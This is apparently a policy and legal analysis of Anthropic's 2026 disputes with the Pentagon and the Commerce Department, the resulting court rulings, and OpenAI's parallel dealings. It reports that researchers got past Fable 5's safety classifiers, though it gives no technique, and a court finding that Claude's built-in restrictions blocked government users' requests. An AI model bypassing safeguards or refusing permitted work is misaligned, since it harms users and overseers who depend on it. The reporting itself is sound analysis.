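Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The company argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

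Both limits conflicted with Hegseth's memo of 9 January 2026, which required "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon AI contract by 8 July.

The dispute grew worse because of an argument about the 3 January raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports in the court record say that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, the defence contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the raid. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about a sensitive operation "raised material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

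On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation.

Hegseth's ultimatum expired more than four months before the deadline in his memo. Anthropic might well have refused in July too, but the extra months would have given the Pentagon time to arrange a replacement and to hear the company's side first. Hegseth signed the determination only after the announcement, on 3 March, and the Pentagon emailed Anthropic a notice the next day. Anthropic (2026) told the court that the determination itself did not arrive until 19 March. By then the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Claude as soon as practical and within 180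 days.

### Why the case ran in two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under both section 3252 and the broader section 4713. The D.C. Circuit explains that section 4713 lets an agency refuse to contract with a supplier and stop other contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit can hear a section 4713 case, while section 3252 cases go to a district court. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the company's suit in the San Francisco district court challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to the agencies, and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic.

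| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the designation and Trump's ban | 8 April: three judges refuse to pause the designation |
| Final ruling | 27 August: the designation is unlawful | 25 September: the designation is lawful, by two votes to one |
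| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, according to the majority; the dissent did not decide |

Because there were two designations, the Pentagon could lose one case and still keep Claude out of its systems. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the designation before it. The court described the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained" and said a pause would put judges in charge of how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported. But it agreed to hear the case quickly.

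### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin decided the San Francisco case without a trial. Both sides had asked her to rule on the written record, as Parloff noted in Lawfare's live account of the July hearing.

Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier. But according to Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, she found that it could not point to a credible threat and had gone much further than changing suppliers. Lin wrote that invoking national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She ruled for Anthropic on every claim except that Trump had exceeded his authority, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

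The Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation. Lin gave weight to this because she thought it inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

The government's lawyers had also described a much narrower measure than the one Hegseth announced. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they told Lin that under section 3252 a contractor could keep using Claude for its commercial customers and for other agencies. They said it could also use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a Pentagon national security system, although the Pentagon might forbid this by other means. If officials had feared sabotage, code written by Claude for military systems should have been among the first things they banned.

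### The D.C. Circuit's majority

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion upholding the section 4713 designation, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The central question was what Congress meant by a supply-chain risk. The statute defines it as the risk that someone will sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. The purpose or effect must be to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works.

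Anthropic argued that this language was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority gave the words their ordinary dictionary meanings, under which "manipulate" means to skilfully arrange, operate or control something, and "deny" means to decline to allow something. Neither meaning requires a bad motive. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

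They then applied the definition to Claude. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into its models, and the D.C. Circuit found that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic replied that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" for models the Pentagon was already running. Katsas thought this did not address the problem, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones forever.

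The statute also requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. One obvious alternative would have been to stop buying Claude directly and review contractors' uses case by case. The majority accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of that review.

The judges also rejected Anthropic's complaint about notice. The Pentagon had claimed urgency and skipped the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires. The judges held that any mistake was harmless, because Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March, argued against the designation, and lost when Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. A chance to object afterwards is weak protection for a supplier, because a company is most likely to change an official's mind before he announces his decision publicly, and Hegseth had announced his on 27 February.

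Throughout the opinion, the majority took the view that judges should defer to the executive on national security. It wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed about the meaning of "manipulate". The word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, and judges often interpret a general word in such a list by the words before it. Henderson concluded that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She found support for this in the statute's legislative history. Anthropic had put its restrictions in its contracts, where the Pentagon could read them, and she did not think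 the law covered a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of such terms.

She also objected to the consequences of the majority's definition. If controlling a product counts as manipulating it, a supplier that openly enforces a limit on its use is certain to meet the definition. Whoever replaces Anthropic will then have to accept the secretary's terms "or risk being designated a national security threat".

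The statute's wording partly supports each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others do not all require malice. But nearly every software company restricts what customers can do with its product, so the majority's definition could cover almost any supplier. The only remaining limits are the secretary's findings that a designation is necessary and that no milder measure would work, and the majority was willing to defer to him on much of both.

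Katsas and Rao had also raised the unpredictability of AI models at the hearing in May. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) pointed out that this is true of AI models in general. This unpredictability is therefore a reason to be cautious about every supplier the Pentagon might use, and a poor reason to single out Anthropic.

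### Whether the rulings conflict

The two courts' statutory rulings can both be right because they applied different laws. Lin considered whether Anthropic resembled an adversary intent on sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit considered whether anyone might control how Claude worked. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

The two courts' statements about retaliation are harder to reconcile, since both courts were looking at the same few weeks. They differ partly because the courts reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, while the D.C. Circuit considered only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The government could have had a contractual reason for the exclusion even if the boycott was vindictive.

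Katsas and Lin also seem to have considered different speech. Katsas considered Anthropic's general advocacy of AI safety, which dated from the company's founding. Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's position in the contract talks, according to Law360. That criticism was much more recent, so the Pentagon's earlier tolerance of the company's views is weaker evidence that it did not retaliate for the criticism.

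### The request for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the court's decision conflicts with precedent and with Lin's ruling.

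Outside lawyers have mostly focused on what the statute means. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words showed which threats it had in mind. He concedes that legislative history cannot settle the question by itself, and some judges give it little weight.

The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will agree to rehear the case because in three major cases since 2018 the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. That is encouraging for Anthropic, but three cases are a small sample and full courts seldom rehear cases. The designation stays in force in the meantime. When Lin ruled in August, Axios expected the government to appeal that decision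 too, so final rulings on both designations could be years away.

### A choice of supplier or a punishment

The Pentagon has a good case that it was choosing a supplier. Its best evidence is the order of events, which Katsas set out in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had always campaigned for limits on AI, and the Pentagon gave it a large contract anyway. In January, Amodei published a long article calling for safeguards on AI weapons. The Pentagon kept negotiating and acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. In his announcement, Hegseth complained of a company seeking "veto power" over military operations, which is an objection to a contract. The January memo also supports the Pentagon's case, because it required the same term of every AI supplier before the talks with Anthropic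 broke down.

A practical worry also lay behind the demand. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". However, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agrees with her that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit that trust was the main issue and that Anthropic might well set "new red lines".

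All of this explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but it does much less to explain why officials went further. An agency that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally cancel the contract or let it end. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observes that the Pentagon instead turned to a rarely used security statute. Trump's order covered agencies that have nothing to do with weapons, and Hegseth told military contractors to cut off all business with Anthropic, including work unconnected to the Pentagon. Neither step was necessary to protect a military operation from an unreliable model.

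Hegseth's language also suggests that the dispute was about more than a contract. In the same announcement he attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Katsas replied that such remarks are seldom a sound basis for judging whether an official acted lawfully. Courts have good reason to be careful, since politicians often insult companies they have legitimate disputes with. But the remarks are still evidence of motive, and hostility to Anthropic's views explains the breadth of the measures better than a concern about reliability does.

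The government's continued interest in Claude is the most disputed piece of evidence. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it in their military work. Anthropic called this a contradiction in its filings at the D.C. Circuit. The Pentagon's defenders can reasonably answer that a transition period is compatible with a real concern about depending on the supplier. Claude was then the only AI system in the classified cloud, and removing it overnight could have endangered the operations that Hegseth wanted to protect.

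Lin found that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which is harder to explain. A military does not usually seek more business from a company it believes will sabotage its software, but it might if it regarded the designation as a bargaining tool. On that account, officials mainly wanted Anthropic to accept the "all lawful uses" term and hoped that a frightening enough penalty would bring it back to negotiations.

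That is probably the best explanation of the episode, and it falls between the two the courts considered. Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon because it refused a contract term, as Katsas concluded. The boycott and the government-wide ban look like punishment for the refusal, made harsher because Amodei had refused in public. One way to test this would be to see how the Pentagon treated a company that quietly refused the same term. OpenAI cannot serve as that comparison because it reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Internal messages about why officials chose such broad measures would be better evidence.

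Fifteen groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. The law professor Rozenshtein filed one of these briefs. Only Thayer filed a brief supporting the government. Many people outside the company evidently thought the precedent might affect them, though the number of briefs doesn't establish who was right about the law.

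The dispute also bears on whether the administration was following a strategy. An AI company could tell from the January memo that it might lose Pentagon contracts if it kept its restrictions, but not that the government would tell the company's other customers to leave.

### What the designation cost

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in March that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. By September, according to Reuters, it was saying that the designation had already cost it billions in business and hurt its reputation ahead of its share sale. Anthropic was trying to show serious harm when it gave both figures, and neither case was a claim for damages, so a court would not have to determine the amount.

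The claim is plausible, but Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than tripled between February and May 2026, while at least one designation was in force. Demand for its models was rising so fast that the company may have lost billions and still grown quickly. A smaller developer with a few large defence customers could have gone out of business before either court ruled.

The dispute also disrupted the Pentagon, which had to replace a system its staff were already using. The Pentagon has said it moved two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers. If that is accurate, the military could do without Claude for most purposes. This would support the view that Anthropic was one supplier among several, and weaken the argument that the Pentagon needed extraordinary powers to escape its dependence on the company. The figure does not measure whether the replacements work as well as Claude.

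Other contractors may do business with Anthropic but may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. A large company may struggle to keep Claude out of that work when its engineers use the same tools on every project. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If many of them do, Anthropic could face much of the boycott that Lin blocked, even if no official enforces it.

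## The June 2026 limits on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in two courts, a Commerce Department order led it to withdraw its two newest models for 18 days. Both belonged to its Mythos line. Anthropic had shared the first Mythos model with a limited group of companies and institutions in April, warning that the model's ability to find software flaws made it too risky to distribute widely. By early June, about 200 firms had access through an invitation-only programme called Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

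### The launch and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing members could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was open to the public, but smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each conversation for signs of hacking and sent suspicious requests to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would reach only harmless material.

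The two sides disagree about whether the government had accepted the launch. A person close to Anthropic said the company had tested Fable 5 with officials and received their approval to deploy it, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An administration official told Axios that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Both statements could be true if the official meant the calls on 12 June, three days after the launch.

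On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Officials spent much of Friday on the phone to Anthropic. White House adviser David Sacks later wrote that they asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. People close to Anthropic say that officials gave the company 90 minutes to pull Fable 5 without explaining the threat, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Amodei reportedly argued that the bypass was narrow. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports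 that the two sides also disagree about whether he was easy to reach that day.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model or making it available to any foreign person, and it threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Under the export rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The restriction therefore covered foreign customers abroad, foreign students in the United States on visas and some of Anthropic's researchers.

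Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality; Lutnick had not ordered the company to cut them off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, called the order a "misunderstanding" and said the company would comply. A developer that already verified its customers' nationality might have kept serving its American users.

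Officials gave different accounts of what would end the restrictions. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Sacks said he hoped Fable 5 would return as soon as Anthropic fixed the flaw. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Unlike repairing a safeguard, securing federal computer networks was largely outside Anthropic's control.

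### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic's senior technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met officials almost every day. Tom Brown, a co-founder, dealt with Lutnick, while Amodei kept his distance to reduce friction. On 18 June two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Commerce for its legal authority, technical evaluations, review process and criteria (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Duncan (2026) reported that they also asked whether rival companies should expect the same treatment. The government had still not officially explained the order.

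Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Friday 26 June. He wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that an annex listed more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. The first letter had kept some of Anthropic's own staff away from a model that the government wanted the company to fix.

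The second letter did not mention Fable 5. Axios reported that other agencies had by then decided it was safe to bring back, but that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited an evaluation by BIS, Commerce's export bureau, of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 was back online on 1 July.

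Commerce did not publish a list of conditions, so most of what is known about the terms comes from Anthropic. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique Amazon reported more than 99 per cent of the time. The drawback is that it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also made four commitments:

- to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with company staff on hand during the tests;
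- to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing;
- to work with other developers on a voluntary security standard.

Some of this was probably part of the bargain, because Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". But Anthropic says its list combines existing work with new proposals, so an outsider cannot tell how much the company conceded to get its models back. Other developers would find it hard to use the list to predict what Commerce might ask of them.

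### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch a new model, GPT-5.6, when Anthropic's went offline, and had already been discussing the release with the administration. The White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser then asked OpenAI to start with a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

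A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives this some support. It reports that the flagship version was competitive with an earlier Mythos model on one test of hacking skill, and that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks.

On 24 June Sam Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to get a wide release soon, The Information reported. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the preview began with around 20 approved organisations on 26 June, the day Commerce eased its limits on Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. This is legally accurate, but OpenAI was answering a request from a government that had just forced its main rival to withdraw two models, and refusing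 would have been a considerable risk.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios that the administration had given its approval by 7 July. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official objected to the word "approval," saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

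This is hard to reconcile with what Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly told Altman two weeks earlier, that he wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. The White House may have been describing the law while Lutnick was describing what he expected in practice, and a company that wants good relations with Washington has to pay attention to both.

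### The case for restricting the models

Officials were worried about more than the flaw Amazon had found. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, though Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. Semafor also reported concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

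These fears explain parts of the order that the bypass does not. Amazon had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, yet Commerce also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was never open to the public. Commerce then restored Mythos 5 first, to a list of named American institutions. That sequence makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the more dangerous model. Lutnick's reference to foreign military intelligence fits these fears too. If the government had good intelligence about Chinese access, it may have had sound reasons to act quickly and say little.

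The evidence about the bypass is much weaker. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the stronger model's full hacking ability. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. It tested several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found they could spot the same software flaws. The company says every model it tried could also reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report.

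Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but some outside specialists agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and said they concerned prompts meant for defensive research, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, spoke to technical staff involved in the dispute and said the problem did not appear to be unique to Anthropic.

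Stamos also organised an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, asking them to lift the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, including executives at Adobe and Zoom and an engineer at Google. They argued that the behaviour Amazon had reported was a normal part of checking code for mistakes and that several other models could do the same. They wanted rules based on scientific evidence, made democratically and enforced openly, with restrictions only "to the minimal extent necessary" to keep Americans safe.

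However, the letter claimed more than its evidence supported. It called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. The letter also said that the government had acted "without any real risk to justify it", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Although the signatories could judge Amazon's findings, they could not rule out the suspected Chinese access.

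Davi Ottenheimer, who works in the security industry and also opposed the government's order, complained that some signatories had earlier described Mythos as a threat and were now playing down its abilities. Zack Korman, co-founder of a security start-up, said that the letter contradicted itself and that most defenders could not get Mythos anyway. His point about access does not apply to Fable 5, which anyone could use until the order.

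The best argument for the order is that officials had to decide before anyone had finished these tests. Anthropic could switch a model back on at any time, but nobody could take back what a foreign intelligence service had already learned from it. That argument justifies a pause of a few days while experts check a serious claim, but it weakens as the pause lengthens, particularly if officials learn that other models still on the market can do the same thing.

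A milder option was to tell the developer about the jailbreak and let it patch the problem, which Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode who signed the letter, described as the normal response. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, reported his view along with suggestions that Amazon had gone to Anthropic before going to the White House. A binding order is easier to defend on Sacks's account, in which officials tried this approach and Amodei turned them down, than on Anthropic's, in which they gave the company an hour and a half and no details. Whether the order was a last resort depends heavily on phone calls for which there is no public record.

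The order looks like an excessive response to the bypass. It may have been a reasonable response to Chinese access, but the government has not published the evidence that would show this.

Many people suspected another motive. Anthropic was still suing over the Pentagon's designation, and Hegseth publicly claimed that the order vindicated cutting the company off. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute.

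The treatment of GPT-5.6 is good evidence against the simplest version of this suspicion, because officials also slowed Anthropic's main rival when its model reached a similar level. But they threatened Anthropic with prosecution, while OpenAI received only a request, partly because it had not yet launched its model. Bad relations may also have contributed, since an administration official told Fox Business that the calls on 12 June had damaged the government's trust in Anthropic.

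### Is using a hosted model an export?

Commerce can require a licence to use a hosted model only if something in the exchange between customer and model counts as an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model.

The model weights are the clearest fit for a control because they are the technology itself. A control on them would mainly affect foreign employees who handle them directly, including some of the researchers Anthropic might need to repair a safeguard. It would not justify cutting off the public, because customers never receive the weights.

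Export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer might qualify if it helped someone build a controlled hacking tool. Anthropic does send its answers to customers abroad. Harvard Law Review argues, however, that Lutnick's letter restricted the models by name and did not identify any answer or any controlled item. Most of the blocked answers would also have been about ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets and homework. To defend a ban on all of them, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate out the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute.

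Access to a model is closest to what the order restricted, but treating access as an export has the weakest support in existing rules. BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. If it now counted access to a model as an export, the same reasoning could affect cloud companies that host models for others. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warned of this uncertainty for the cloud industry.

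The letter cited two authorities. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control specialist told Reuters that Commerce had never used that section before. The other is a regulation on exports for military-intelligence purposes in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

Harvard Law Review finds the second choice odd, because Lutnick restricted people from every foreign country and did not say what military use the models would serve. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* similarly notes that such letters normally restrict dealings with specific parties. Commerce could answer that a narrower ban would have been easy to evade, because a foreign intelligence service can open an account through a front company in a friendly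 country. That reasonably explains the letter's breadth, but it does not show that a conversation with a chatbot is an export.

The administration had also dropped Biden's diffusion rule, which would have been a better tool, although it would have covered model weights and not ordinary use. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but Congress has exempted "informational materials" from it, and a model's answers arguably qualify. Harvard Law Review concludes that the legal basis for the order was new and uncertain. Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, considered that basis plausible on its face and stronger than the Pentagon's case for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

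Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, challenged the order in court. It had built its software for lawyers, which helps them draft documents and manage cases, on Anthropic's models, and its developers include Canadians working in Canada. It sued in Washington on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported Legion's argument that the order went beyond the 2018 act and the main sanctions statute and violated the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion asked the judge to strike down the order and planned to seek a temporary block in the meantime.

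Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said that other companies building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether access to a hosted model is an export, so Commerce can make the same argument again.

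It may also be hard to get a ruling next time. An order that lasts two or three weeks will often end before a court can act on it, and developers, who have the most to lose, have good reason to negotiate instead of suing. Anthropic sued the Pentagon within days of its formal designation in March, but in June it stayed out of Legion's case and publicly thanked the administration for its partnership.

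### What other developers could learn

Anthropic launched Fable 5 before agencies had finished designing the voluntary tests under Executive Order 14409. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had nonetheless told the company its launch would be the first test case. Commerce did not breach the order by requiring a licence, because the clause against compulsory licensing applies only to the voluntary framework and Lutnick used a separate law.

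Other companies could see that it was easier for officials to stop a model than to let it back. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the June order had received no interagency review and that the law did not require one. Treasury and White House officials were involved in the calls. Even so, Lutnick could act within about a day of Amazon's warning, but Fable 5's return had to wait for the Pentagon and the NSA.

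The most useful guidance came from an unnamed official, who told Axios shortly after the shutdown that other models then on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. Nolan reported that any future model exceeding that level would have to go through the government before release. The handling of GPT-5.6 was consistent with this. A careful developer could therefore compare its next model with Mythos on hacking tests, show it to officials early if the scores were close, and keep experts available to answer questions. It could also build a way to check customers' nationality in case Commerce sent another letter.

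Early testing would not have guaranteed that a model stayed available, though. If Reuters's source was right, Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and got its approval, but still lost the model three days after launch. Developers could not tell from this which official's approval counts, or whether anyone can give lasting approval.

It also could not tell how bad a jailbreak has to be before the government acts. Anthropic says no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so every company should expect someone to find one. It has proposed a scale for rating them and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low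 on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. The scale would help companies predict federal action only if officials agreed to use it.

Neither company disputed that the government should have a role. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, as long as there were protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. On 12 June, Anthropic complained that Commerce had not used a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI wrote that approval by request should not become the "long-term default" and asked for a repeatable process.

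The most practical unknown for a company setting a launch date was how long to allow for a government decision. OpenAI waited 13 days between its preview and its public release, and Anthropic waited 18 days for Commerce to withdraw its order. Officials had not committed in advance to a decision deadline in either case.

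## Contracts, ownership stakes and voluntary agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic both negotiated their way out of the June 2026 restrictions, and neither settlement produced a rule that other companies could rely on. In much of federal AI policy, officials similarly bargain with one or a few companies at a time over what they will supply, share or promise.

### Military contracts and OpenAI's agreement

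In 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. It does not have to spend any of that money. The contracts are "other transaction" agreements, which Congress exempted from most procurement rules so that the military could buy prototypes quickly. Officials can therefore negotiate different terms with each company.

On the night of 27 February 2026, hours after Trump and Hegseth moved to cut off Anthropic, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. He said the contract reflected two principles: no domestic mass surveillance of Americans, and human responsibility for the use of force. Anthropic had just lost its Pentagon work over limits on the same two subjects.

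OpenAI published parts of the text the next day. The Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes, the term that Anthropic had refused. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also keeps some practical control by running its models only in the cloud, maintaining its own safety filters, and keeping staff with security clearances involved.

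Critics objected that a limit tied to existing law does not prevent harmful uses that are legal. Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the contract to ban intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services without a further change to the contract. Altman conceded that the rushed announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

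The two companies differed mainly over who decides which uses are allowed. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold even if a use was legal, while OpenAI mostly accepted the legal limits and relied on its technical controls for the rest. This difference was small compared with the difference in how the government treated them.

OpenAI's position may also be less secure than it looked in March. Its safety filters could stop the models from doing what government users ask, and the same concern counted against Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Trump's June memorandum demands that suppliers not restrict systems American forces depend on, which would also give the Pentagon grounds to reopen the contract.

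### AI tools for a dollar or less

Civilian agencies got their AI tools almost free. In August 2025 the General Services Administration announced that OpenAI would supply each agency with a year of ChatGPT for $1. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and Google priced Gemini at 47 cents per agency. In September xAI agreed to charge 42 cents for 18 months.

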